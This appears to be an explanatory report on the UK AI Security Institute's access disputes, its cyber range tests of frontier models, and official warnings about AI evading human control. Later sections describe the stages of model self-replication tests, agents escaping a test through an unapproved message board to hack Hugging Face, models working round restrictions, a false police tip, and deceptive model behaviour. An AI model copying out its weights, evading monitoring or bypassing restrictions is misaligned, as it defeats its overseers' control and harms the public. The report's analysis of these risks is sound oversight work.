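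CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* reported that safeguards were improving, but that testers could still get round the protections of every system and that some companies protected their models better than others. If a safeguard once took a novice ten minutes to get round and now takes an expert several days, it will stop most people who might misuse the model, but not a well-funded foreign intelligence service.

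The differences between companies may matter more. A fraudster who wants a script written will look for the least protected model that is good enough. The industry's best safeguards therefore protect the public only against harms that require the most capable models. This is a reason for AISI to test widely, including models from companies that are less eager to give it access.

The report describes models from 2024 and 2025. Developers have since replaced most of them, so judging how dangerous today's models are requires newer tests.

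### From "Safety" to "Security"

Kyle announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter ten days later, he explained that he wanted the name to reflect serious risks with security implications, and he thought this was what the public expected of such a body. He also wrote that the AI abilities most important to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months.

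Alongside the change, Kyle set up a criminal misuse team in the institute to study crime and security threats directly with the Home Office. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), the government praised American companies for taking security risks seriously but said Britain had to examine everyone's models, open or closed.

Kyle also ruled out AISI work on bias or freedom of speech, which he said his department was handling through other programmes. One was the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems.

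This division makes practical sense. AISI is small, and its particular advantages are early access to models and help from people with classified knowledge. These are little use for finding out whether a recruitment tool rejects too many black applicants, which requires data on real decisions. An employer or an equality regulator is more likely to have that data.

But the division makes sense only if somebody else does the other half properly. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) suggests that nobody has. The committee credited the government with reducing some risks, especially in national security. It also found that AI threatened people's rights to equality and privacy, that the law was "patchy and confused", and that no single body coordinated regulation. Its examples included AI that profiles prisoners in ways that harm ethnic minorities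 most.

The partnership with Dstl raises a different concern because Dstl belongs to the Ministry of Defence, and armed forces may want to use the same abilities that AISI is meant to worry about. When scientists report that a model is dangerously good at something, a colleague could see that ability as useful. The government would presumably answer that AISI needs Dstl's expertise and cannot get it anywhere else, which is true for chemical weapons. It would be more reassuring if somebody outside defence also checked the conclusions.

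Loss of control remained part of AISI's work after the name change. Kyle ended his letter by raising the possibility of harm from AI models themselves, as well as from the people who misuse them.

### How AISI lost its early access in 2026

News emerged on 9 September 2026 that Anthropic had withheld its new model, Mythos 5.1, from AISI, the first sign of trouble with the institute's access. Anthropic had made the model available only to a set of American organisations, so AISI could not sign up as a customer either. The company said it was working with the US government to widen access to partners in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

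On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) called the request the institute's second blow of the month.

The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

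The US government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). There is some sense in a government repairing its own systems before many other people have a model that is very good at finding software flaws. But British hospitals and ministries use much of the same software, so British officials knew less about a threat to their own systems for as long as the American review lasted.

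A senior American official also told Politico that these were American companies and that it had been policy for the United States to review every new frontier model first. This is hard to reconcile with AISI's record of testing Anthropic's models before release. Earlier American reviews may have been quick enough for AISI to run its own tests before launch, or officials may have only recently begun to insist on going first.

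On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Anthropic, which had already held back Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, more than a month before the reversal.

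On 12 October the British government announced in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". It did not explain what the work was. The phrase most likely refers to the talks that ended the American hold, because the announcement came a day after the Telegraph's report. Ministers did not say whether Britain had accepted any conditions, such as letting American testers finish first or storing the models more securely.

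The wording also suggests that AISI missed the chance to test some models before release. If "the latest generation" includes the models launched on 22 September, AISI was evaluating them nearly three weeks after their release. Tests after release can still lead to better safeguards, but they cannot inform the decision to launch.

### The argument over legal powers

British governments have considered giving AISI a basis in law for some time. After the 2024 committee report, the government agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies making the most powerful models. It also intended to put AISI on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, so the legislation might not have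 given AISI the power to demand models.

By July 2025 ministers sounded less keen on giving AISI statutory powers. When an MP asked whether it would get them, the minister Feryal Clark replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Under that approach, a medical regulator deals with AI in medicine and a financial regulator with AI in banking. This works well for a tool that reads X-rays, but much less well for a general model whose most worrying use, such as breaking into a power company, is one no regulator has approved.

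The question of whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient came back in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI agents got out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, put it to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in a letter that the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She sent the letter on 4 September, five days before the news about Mythos 5.1.

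Another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee chaired by Liam Byrne, took up the issue in October. It heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The companies also answered questions about their work with AISI, and AISI staff appeared last (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

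The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises AISI's work but identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers to get access to models. The MPs argue that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee that AISI will see a model before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

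Events in September had just justified the first of these worries. The last is more fundamental, because access alone would not solve it. AISI could get every model a month before release, find a serious danger, and still be unable to stop the company from releasing it. The committee therefore listed other gaps alongside access, including the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and a power to restrict or halt a model's use. It wanted the government, answering to Parliament, to decide how much risk the country should accept.

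It is less clear that a British power would have prevented what happened in September, since the obstacle was the White House. A legal duty might have helped a little, because the Americans had made a request and a company could have replied that British law left it no choice. But the US government could then have turned its request into an order. Stan notes that earlier in the year it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. An American company would almost certainly obey the US government if British and US orders conflicted.

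The committee acknowledged that most leading developers are based in the US and China, beyond Britain's legal reach. Britain's main leverage would be its market. It could forbid the sale of models that AISI had not examined, so companies that wanted British customers would have to cooperate. A company that objected could launch late in the UK or stay away, and much of the harm would fall on British businesses. Such a law would also do little about foreign open-weight models that people can download.

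Supporters of the voluntary system can also argue that it gets AISI better information. Companies are probably more candid with AISI because it is not a regulator. A law can make a company deliver a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to make the company's engineers answer questions, explain how a filter works and mention odd behaviour they have noticed. Lawyers might start to vet every answer, particularly if AISI's findings could lead to a fine or a ban.

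This is a good argument for keeping AISI's scientists separate from whoever imposes penalties, but a weaker one against having any powers at all. Parliament could require developers to provide a model for testing before selling it in Britain, and leave closer technical cooperation voluntary, as it is now. The duty would mainly affect companies that don't already cooperate, such as the developers that withheld their models from the institute in 2024.

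Narayan gave an older example of the same problem in a speech on 12 October, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers in the early factories, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 it appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. AISI is in roughly the opposite position, with plenty of expertise and no powers. Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but did not commit to a law on access. Three weeks before the speech, he had told Byrne in a letter only that he was keeping the full range of interventions under consideration (Narayan, 2026).

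Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI depend less on early access. They propose that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers, who could use its free testing software, Inspect, and that it do more research on how to verify what AI systems and their makers have done. This would give AISI useful work if a company or a foreign government shut it out again. However, it would not replace early testing, because outside firms without access to an unreleased model could not test it either.

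The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved closer to the committee's position on 30 November, when he gave MPs four principles for controlling AI. One was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing risks, possibly from inside the companies. Byrne, who published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), told Burnham that the principles echoed his committee's report. Putting inspectors inside a company would go well beyond the present arrangement, in which the company chooses what to send.

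Burnham said he had spoken directly to the leading laboratories, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry now wanted governments to intervene. If so, a law on access might lose the government less goodwill than ministers have feared. Byrne was more doubtful, and told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

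## The November 2026 test in which AI models took over a hardened network

By November 2026 AISI was again testing American models before their release. From 10 to 13 November it tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, an imitation company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. The model reached its target in all 12 runs, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI published the results on 1 December, and the same day the NCSC told British organisations to reassess their cyber risks.

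### What a cyber range measures

AISI began in 2023 by asking models questions about hacking. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver finds a weakness in a system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. Each puzzle tests one skill in isolation. AISI's Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) criticised the puzzles in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* as unrealistic and too simple, with little of the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. The puzzles were also getting too easy, since no model could solve an expert-level one before April 2025, but a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

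A cyber range connects computers, accounts and services much as a company would. Testers give the model a starting point and a goal. To reach the goal, it has to link dozens of steps, keep track of what it has found on each machine, and recover when an idea fails.

For most of 2026 AISI's main range was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company with about 20 computers. It has 32 steps, so testers can see how far a model got as well as whether it finished. AISI has estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, though its researchers estimated 14 in an earlier paper.

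That paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, so an attacker could get further without extra skill by paying for more tokens. Even so, the best run completed only 22 steps.

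In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May it was succeeding in 6 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by then the model had also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, after failing a month earlier.

AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks a model can complete alone, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, which means nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether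 they mark the start of a new, faster trend.

These tests gave AISI little evidence about well-defended companies, because its ranges had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. After the April test, AISI said only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly protected networks that it already had access to. AISI promised to build harder ranges.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

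Zero Energy is the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The network has three separate parts for general business, systems management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, and security software on individual machines (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*).

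The Last Ones, the earlier range, contained a chain of weaknesses that its designers had chosen for the models to find. Nobody planted a route through Zero Energy, and experts had found no complete route before the models tried. A success on Zero Energy is therefore more informative, though how impressive it is depends partly on how long the experts had looked. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were weak or the network was impossible to break.

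SpecterOps has a business interest in OpenAI's models looking powerful. On 5 November, five days before the test of GPT-6.2 Astra began, SpecterOps (2026) announced that it had joined OpenAI's partner network and would use OpenAI's cyber models in security work for its customers. There is no sign that this affected the result. AISI ran the test, and it had already relied on SpecterOps for its earlier ranges, according to a testimonial in the firm's *Cyber Ranges for AI*. An Anthropic model was the first to solve those earlier ranges. But AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI models. Results for other companies' models would be useful, and AISI expects to test some.

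### What the models achieved

AISI gave the models a computer connected to the network and told them to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part. It gave them no passwords and no hints about how to do this. It also switched off the safeguards that would normally make the models refuse (AISI Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

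GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to solve the range and used about $168 of tokens. The "five hours" in the headlines comes from a single run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved the range in all 11 runs that finished, but needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

| AISI reported | Range | Model | Complete solutions |
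|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

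GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be well below 100%. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. Every run used the same network, so the score measures how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can solve Zero Energy, not how many other networks it could solve.

How the models worked may matter more than their score. They formed hypotheses about the hardened systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. A company can prepare for known attack methods by closing the gaps they use, but this helps much less against an intruder that can work out new methods.

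AISI took five months to build the range, and the models solved it the first time they were tested. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote on X, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI already needs a harder test, because it cannot identify the most capable model with one that every new model passes.

The result also bears on OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cyber security if it can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal, or if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High". It rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" when it launched the model in mid-November, and AISI thought its own results supported that rating for both Astra models.

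Irregular, another evaluator, had reached a more cautious conclusion about GPT-6 Astra in September. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two evaluators used different targets, which may explain the disagreement. "Hardened" also has no fixed meaning, and Zero Energy was less hardened than AISI had intended.

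### What the flaws in the test do to the conclusion

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's defences and break in through its internet-facing machines, but a mistake in the network's configuration let them skip that step and reach protected internal systems. The test therefore shows what the models could do once they had a foothold, not that they could have got in from outside. This narrower finding is still worrying, because real intruders often get their foothold with a stolen password or a phishing message. The mistake also didn't make the range easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded.

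The lack of defenders is a more serious limit. Zero Energy's machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching, and no person or AI responded to signs of an attack. In April AISI had said that its future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time response, so this test was only part of the harder one it had planned. The model was active for over 15 hours in a typical run, which would have given an alert team time to notice and disconnect it.

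Irregular's results suggest that this could matter a lot. On its evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. If those tasks are a fair measure of stealth, the newer model was much better at breaking into systems but no better at hiding. The AI agents the NCSC observed in real attacks that autumn were also noisy. A company with good round-the-clock monitoring may therefore be much safer than Zero Energy was. But many organisations have nobody monitoring their networks overnight, and the fastest run was short enough to finish in one night.

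AISI also had to turn off some Windows protections, including one that isolates login credentials from the rest of the machine, because they worked badly on the range's virtual machines. This matters because the models' task was to obtain an administrator's login credentials. A careful company might well have had those protections on, and nobody knows how much they would have slowed the models. The machines also had no security updates from September 2026 onwards, which would be poor practice at a large bank but is probably better than average for a small manufacturer.

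Some differences from a real company made the test harder, because Zero Energy had no staff for the models to trick and no forgotten old servers. The whole network ran on the company's own machines, which AISI acknowledged is unusual today. Most organisations now depend on cloud services to check who is logging in, and a model that can take over Zero Energy might do better or worse against them.

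The $168 covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also need servers, a way to avoid being traced, and a capable model without safeguards, which OpenAI does not sell to the public. It would therefore be wrong to tell a board of directors that someone can break into its network for $168. But even if the true cost were twenty times as high, it would be under $3,400, far less than ransomware gangs demand, so cost is unlikely to protect anyone for long.

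The test may also underestimate the danger. AISI thought that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve the results, and it did not measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. A criminal could spend a few minutes helping the model past an obstacle instead of leaving it to work alone for 15 hours.

### From the test to the NCSC's warning

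In a blog post by Peter Haigh, the NCSC warned that it was possible, "perhaps likely", that models like these could break into some UK enterprise networks unaided. AISI had reported on one artificial network, so the NCSC had to make further assumptions to draw conclusions about real ones.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that many real networks are no better defended than Zero Energy. The NCSC is well placed to judge this because it helped review the range's design and sees inside British companies when it helps them after an attack. Its chief executive's complaint about decades of cheap technology also supports the premise. Outsiders have no survey that compares Zero Energy with a sample of British networks, so they have to trust the agency's experience. But the premise seems very likely to be true, because most companies have not spent five months securing a small new network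 with help from specialists.

The NCSC also has to assume that the models could get into a network from outside, since "unaided" means that nobody gives them initial access. Zero Energy provides almost no evidence that they can, because of the configuration mistake. The NCSC's own account of the autumn attacks is better evidence, since agents running on cheaper models sometimes got in.

The argument also assumes that at least some of these companies would not notice the intruder in time. Zero Energy does not support this either, because it had nobody watching for intruders. But it is hard to believe that every British company with a weak network has an excellent security team.

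The words "a proportion" make the judgement much easier to defend, because it would be true even if only one network in fifty were vulnerable. The April test had nearly supported it already, since Mythos Preview could take over weakly defended networks once it had access. The November test added evidence that following good practice no longer clearly puts a company outside the vulnerable group. A rough estimate of that group's size would have been more useful, but the NCSC may not have one.

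"Perhaps likely" is also vague, and it is not on the probability yardstick that the NCSC uses for every judgement in its formal assessments. It could mean that Haigh put the chance a little below 55%, where "likely" begins, or that he was unsure whether it was above or below that threshold. A looser phrase is understandable in a blog post written soon after the test, but it makes the warning hard to compare with the agency's 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027.

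The judgement is also about what models can do, whereas the NCSC's forecasts to 2028 concern the behaviour of criminals and states. To use this capability in an attack, a hostile actor would need a model of this strength without its safeguards.

The practical advice changed less than the tone. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, the NCSC now considers any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date, but its recommendations are the same as before, and it wants organisations to carry them out faster. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the main ones as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates within hours.

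This advice is reasonable even if Zero Energy does not resemble a real company. Reducing exposure makes it harder for an attacker to get the foothold that the models received by accident. Fast updates protect against known flaws, but they help less against a model that can find new ones. The result also gives companies a reason to pay for monitoring, because AISI has not shown that these models can take over a network that someone is monitoring.

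### How long defenders have

OpenAI's safeguards protect people only until an open-weight model of the same strength appears. AISI has therefore measured how far open models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

The researchers took two of the strongest open models of mid-2026, both Chinese, and looked for earlier closed models with similar scores. They gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The easiest tasks could be done by a technically minded beginner, and the hardest needed more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

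On the longer attack in The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI bases its headline estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on these two comparisons for GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this range than a seven-month-old closed model that was not among the best even when new. The lag on long attacks may therefore be larger than the headline estimate, at least for some open models. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

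Safeguards barely hindered the models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were much cheaper to run than the closed models they matched. At advertised prices, 100 million tokens on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The next leading open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, fitted the pattern. In July AISI and its American counterpart tested it and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its average was close to the 16 that AISI had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, which suggests a lag of about five months.

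TechInformed reported that Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, so anyone who wants to run it would need to rent a large amount of specialised hardware. A state or a rich criminal group could do that.

If the same lag applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched in mid-November 2026, an open model with similar cyber abilities would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027. An organisation that reviews its security once a year might not do so before then. A hospital that needs eighteen months to replace an old system could not finish in time, and would do better to disconnect the system from the internet or put it behind extra barriers.

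This estimate could be too short. AISI measured the lag against closed models released by February 2026, before the big jump that began with Mythos Preview. It warned that its results do not predict whether open models will make the same jump. The most capable American models were still well ahead of Kimi K3 in July. If Chinese developers find it harder to reach GPT-6 Astra's level than to make the earlier advances, defenders could have a year or more.

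But planning on that would be unwise, because attackers do not have to wait for an open model. They can steal the weights of a closed one, get round its safeguards, or buy access through the illegal resellers that the NCSC has already seen in use. The lag has also been shrinking. Defenders can use the months before an open model arrives only if they have access to the strongest closed models, or if somebody else uses those models to find and repair weaknesses in the software they depend on. Most smaller organisations will have to wait for their suppliers to release fixes, and then install them quickly.

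## Warnings about AI escaping human control, from MI5 in 2025 to the Prime Minister in 2026

In October 2025 the head of MI5 spoke publicly about the danger of an AI system acting against people's wishes without anyone telling it to. The security services have more experience with human threats, and know how to look for a criminal who uses a stolen model to hack into a hospital. Thirteen months later AISI's directors gave the Prime Minister a much more urgent version of the same warning about AI.

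### What the agency heads have said

Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, gave his annual speech on threats to the UK, *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (McCallum, 2025), on 16 October 2025. Most of it covered terrorism, Russia, Iran and China, and he turned to AI near the end. He began by saying that would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for propaganda, weapons research and reconnaissance, and that hostile states were using it to manipulate elections and improve their cyber attacks. He said MI5 used AI too, for example to search a large collection of images for the one with a gun in it.

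He said that MI5 also had to think about autonomous AI systems that might one day "evade human oversight and control". He said he was wary of hype, was not predicting "Hollywood movie scenarios", and considered himself mostly an optimist about technology. But he said it would be reckless to ignore the possibility that AI could cause harm, even though it might never "mean" to.

McCallum was vaguer about what MI5 was doing. He said the service needed to "scope out" the risks and that people would expect MI5, GCHQ and AISI to be "thinking deeply" about them. He ended with "We're on the case" but named no team, budget or deadline. He had described something closer to planning than to the operation suggested by The Independent's report that British spies had "begun work on tackling" rogue AI.

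Three weeks later a Home Office minister, Lord Hanson, gave slightly more detail in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Hanson, 2025). He said the Home Office was working with the intelligence agencies, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, to assess threats and shape policy. One aim was to make sure AI systems act in line with human values and their operators' intentions. That is an unsolved research problem, and AISI is much better equipped to work on it than MI5.

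In a speech on 13 October 2026, MI5's head, McCallum, launched an AI Threat Assessment Centre, as Khanna reported in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (2026). He said his greatest worry about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He also described AI as a risk in itself.

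It is unclear how much time the new centre will spend on that last risk. Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, welcomed the centre in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats*, but her example was a fake newsreader that supporters of Islamic State had made with AI. A centre focused on terrorist propaganda would be useful but would do little about AI systems that act on their own.

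The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, gave the strongest warning so far at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026. She spoke of "imminent recursive self-improvement" and said there must be ways to stop AI's capabilities from outgrowing people's ability to control them, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026). She wanted developers to open their laboratories to testing and to keep humans involved in every key decision. She also said MI6 was "with the labs", which gave it an unusual view of both the promise and the danger.

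### What a security service can do when nobody is behind the threat

MI5 mostly investigates people. It reads suspects' messages, follows them, recruits informants among their friends and helps the police to arrest them. It also tries to deter them, and McCallum said he wanted the country's adversaries to "think twice". An AI system has no friends whom MI5 could recruit as informants, and nobody knows whether the threat of punishment would deter it.

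Protective security is more promising, because measures that make an AI laboratory's model weights hard to steal also make it harder for the model to copy them out by itself. MI5 includes the National Protective Security Authority, which advises companies on guarding their buildings, supply chains and valuable ideas.

MI5's experience with disloyal employees may help too. An AI agent inside a company, like a member of staff, has passwords, access to files and some freedom to act. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* treats such agents as a kind of insider, but suggests that a bad one would be hard to spot early. Security staff already struggle to find reliable warning signs in people, and they know even less about what to look for in an AI.

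Investigators can put a copy of an AI insider back into the same situation a thousand times and watch what it does, which they can't do with a suspected spy. AISI used this method after its own agents went wrong in July 2026. The method is less useful if the model can tell that it is in a test.

RUSI also points out that most AI systems can do little to physical objects directly, so they would need to work through something else, such as the controls of a power station. They could also work through people. McCallum described how Russian intelligence officers, many of whom European governments have expelled, now recruit strangers on social media, instruct them through encrypted apps and pay them in cryptocurrency. An AI agent could in principle do the same. MI5 would then have human suspects to arrest and messages to trace, but it could start the investigation without knowing whether a human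 or an AI was giving the orders.

A company will usually have built or run the AI system, and its staff are likely to notice trouble before any intelligence agency does. MI5 can ask them for help. But if the company has simply been careless and wants to keep quiet about it, dealing with it is a job for a regulator, and Britain doesn't have one for frontier AI.

### Whether MI5's legal duties cover it

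The Security Service Act 1989 makes MI5 responsible for protecting national security, "in particular" against espionage, terrorism, sabotage, the agents of foreign powers, and actions intended to overthrow or undermine parliamentary democracy. MI5 must also protect the country's economic well-being from threats from "persons outside the British Islands", and since 1996 it has helped the police with serious crime. These definitions limit what MI5 may collect, because the director general is legally required to ensure that it gathers only the information it needs for its functions.

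On a broad reading, a runaway AI system is plainly within MI5's remit. The words "in particular" introduce examples, so the duty to protect national security extends beyond them. An AI agent that shut down the electricity grid would endanger the country as much as a saboteur who did the same. Parliament also used "persons" in the economic clause but not in the main one, which suggests that it did not mean to limit the main duty to human threats. Courts are unlikely to object, because in the Rehman case of 2001 the Law Lords accepted that the government has wide discretion to decide what national security requires.

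The narrower reading is based on everything on the list being something people do, usually on purpose. Sabotage, for example, is deliberate by definition. An AI system that causes damage because its developers trained it badly may have more in common with a failing dam or an epidemic, which can be a national emergency but which nobody expects MI5 to investigate. The Act also set limits on a secret organisation with intrusive powers, which is a reason to hesitate before extending its wording to a new kind of problem.

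The broad reading fits the text better, but its supporters still have to deal with surveillance law, which Parliament wrote mainly with human suspects in mind. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a targeted warrant to intercept communications normally names a person, an organisation or a set of premises. A warrant to hack equipment can cover any equipment being used for a particular activity, perhaps even if the user is not a person. If a rogue AI agent were running on rented servers in the UK, MI5 could probably get permission to hack them if a minister and a judicial commissioner agreed that this was necessary and proportionate.

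A separate law, the Intelligence Services Act 1994, governs MI6 and GCHQ. It ties MI6's work to the "actions or intentions" of people abroad. That suits Metreweli's interest in what states and rogue actors do with AI, but it fits an autonomous system badly. GCHQ's functions fit much better, because the Act defines them partly in terms of signals and the equipment that produces them. GCHQ also has the skills to find copies of a program scattered across the internet. If an AI system escaped, MI5 would have a good claim to be involved, but GCHQ would probably do most of the searching.

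### Evidence from tests and from real incidents

When McCallum spoke in 2025, nearly all the evidence came from experiments. AISI had been testing whether models could copy themselves onto computers that the models' owners do not control, because a model that can do this is much harder to switch off. To succeed, a model would have to obtain money or computing power, copy out its weights, install them on new machines and keep them running undetected.

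In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published two months after the speech, AISI said that success in the early stages had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The models still failed at later stages, and a model has to complete every stage. Even if it had an independent 60% chance at each of the four steps above, it would complete all of them only about 13% of the time. But an agent can try again, and ten attempts at 13% each would give it about a 75% chance of at least one success.

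The models in those tests did not reach 60% at the later stages, so the true figure for 2025 was far lower. But the tests are now old, and models have since become much better at hacking, which takes some of the same skills as staying hidden on someone else's computer.

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unapproved message board, then hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to Chi Onwurah's September letter to the AI minister, which the House of Commons published. The message board may be the most worrying part, because a company that checks each agent separately could miss a plan that several agents worked out together.

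Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 9 October 2026, four days before McCallum's second speech. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Usually the model had met a restriction and found a way round it instead of stopping. Dhar and Sedoc (2026) call some of these actions illegal in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

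In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. According to an October 2026 Fortune report, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The model could do this because it had internet access and nobody was watching it closely. Filling in a web form doesn't take great intelligence, so testing only the most powerful models would not have prevented the incident.

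In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had found six more instances of models acting deceptively, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). It also said it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. The admission is more credible because OpenAI sells these models and so has strong reasons not to make it.

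None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because people could still stop the agents. There is also no sign that the agents wanted freedom or power. They appear to have treated restrictions as obstacles to completing a task. This is close to McCallum's point that AI might cause harm without meaning to. It is also a reason to take the incidents seriously, since developers routinely give agents difficult tasks.

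### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

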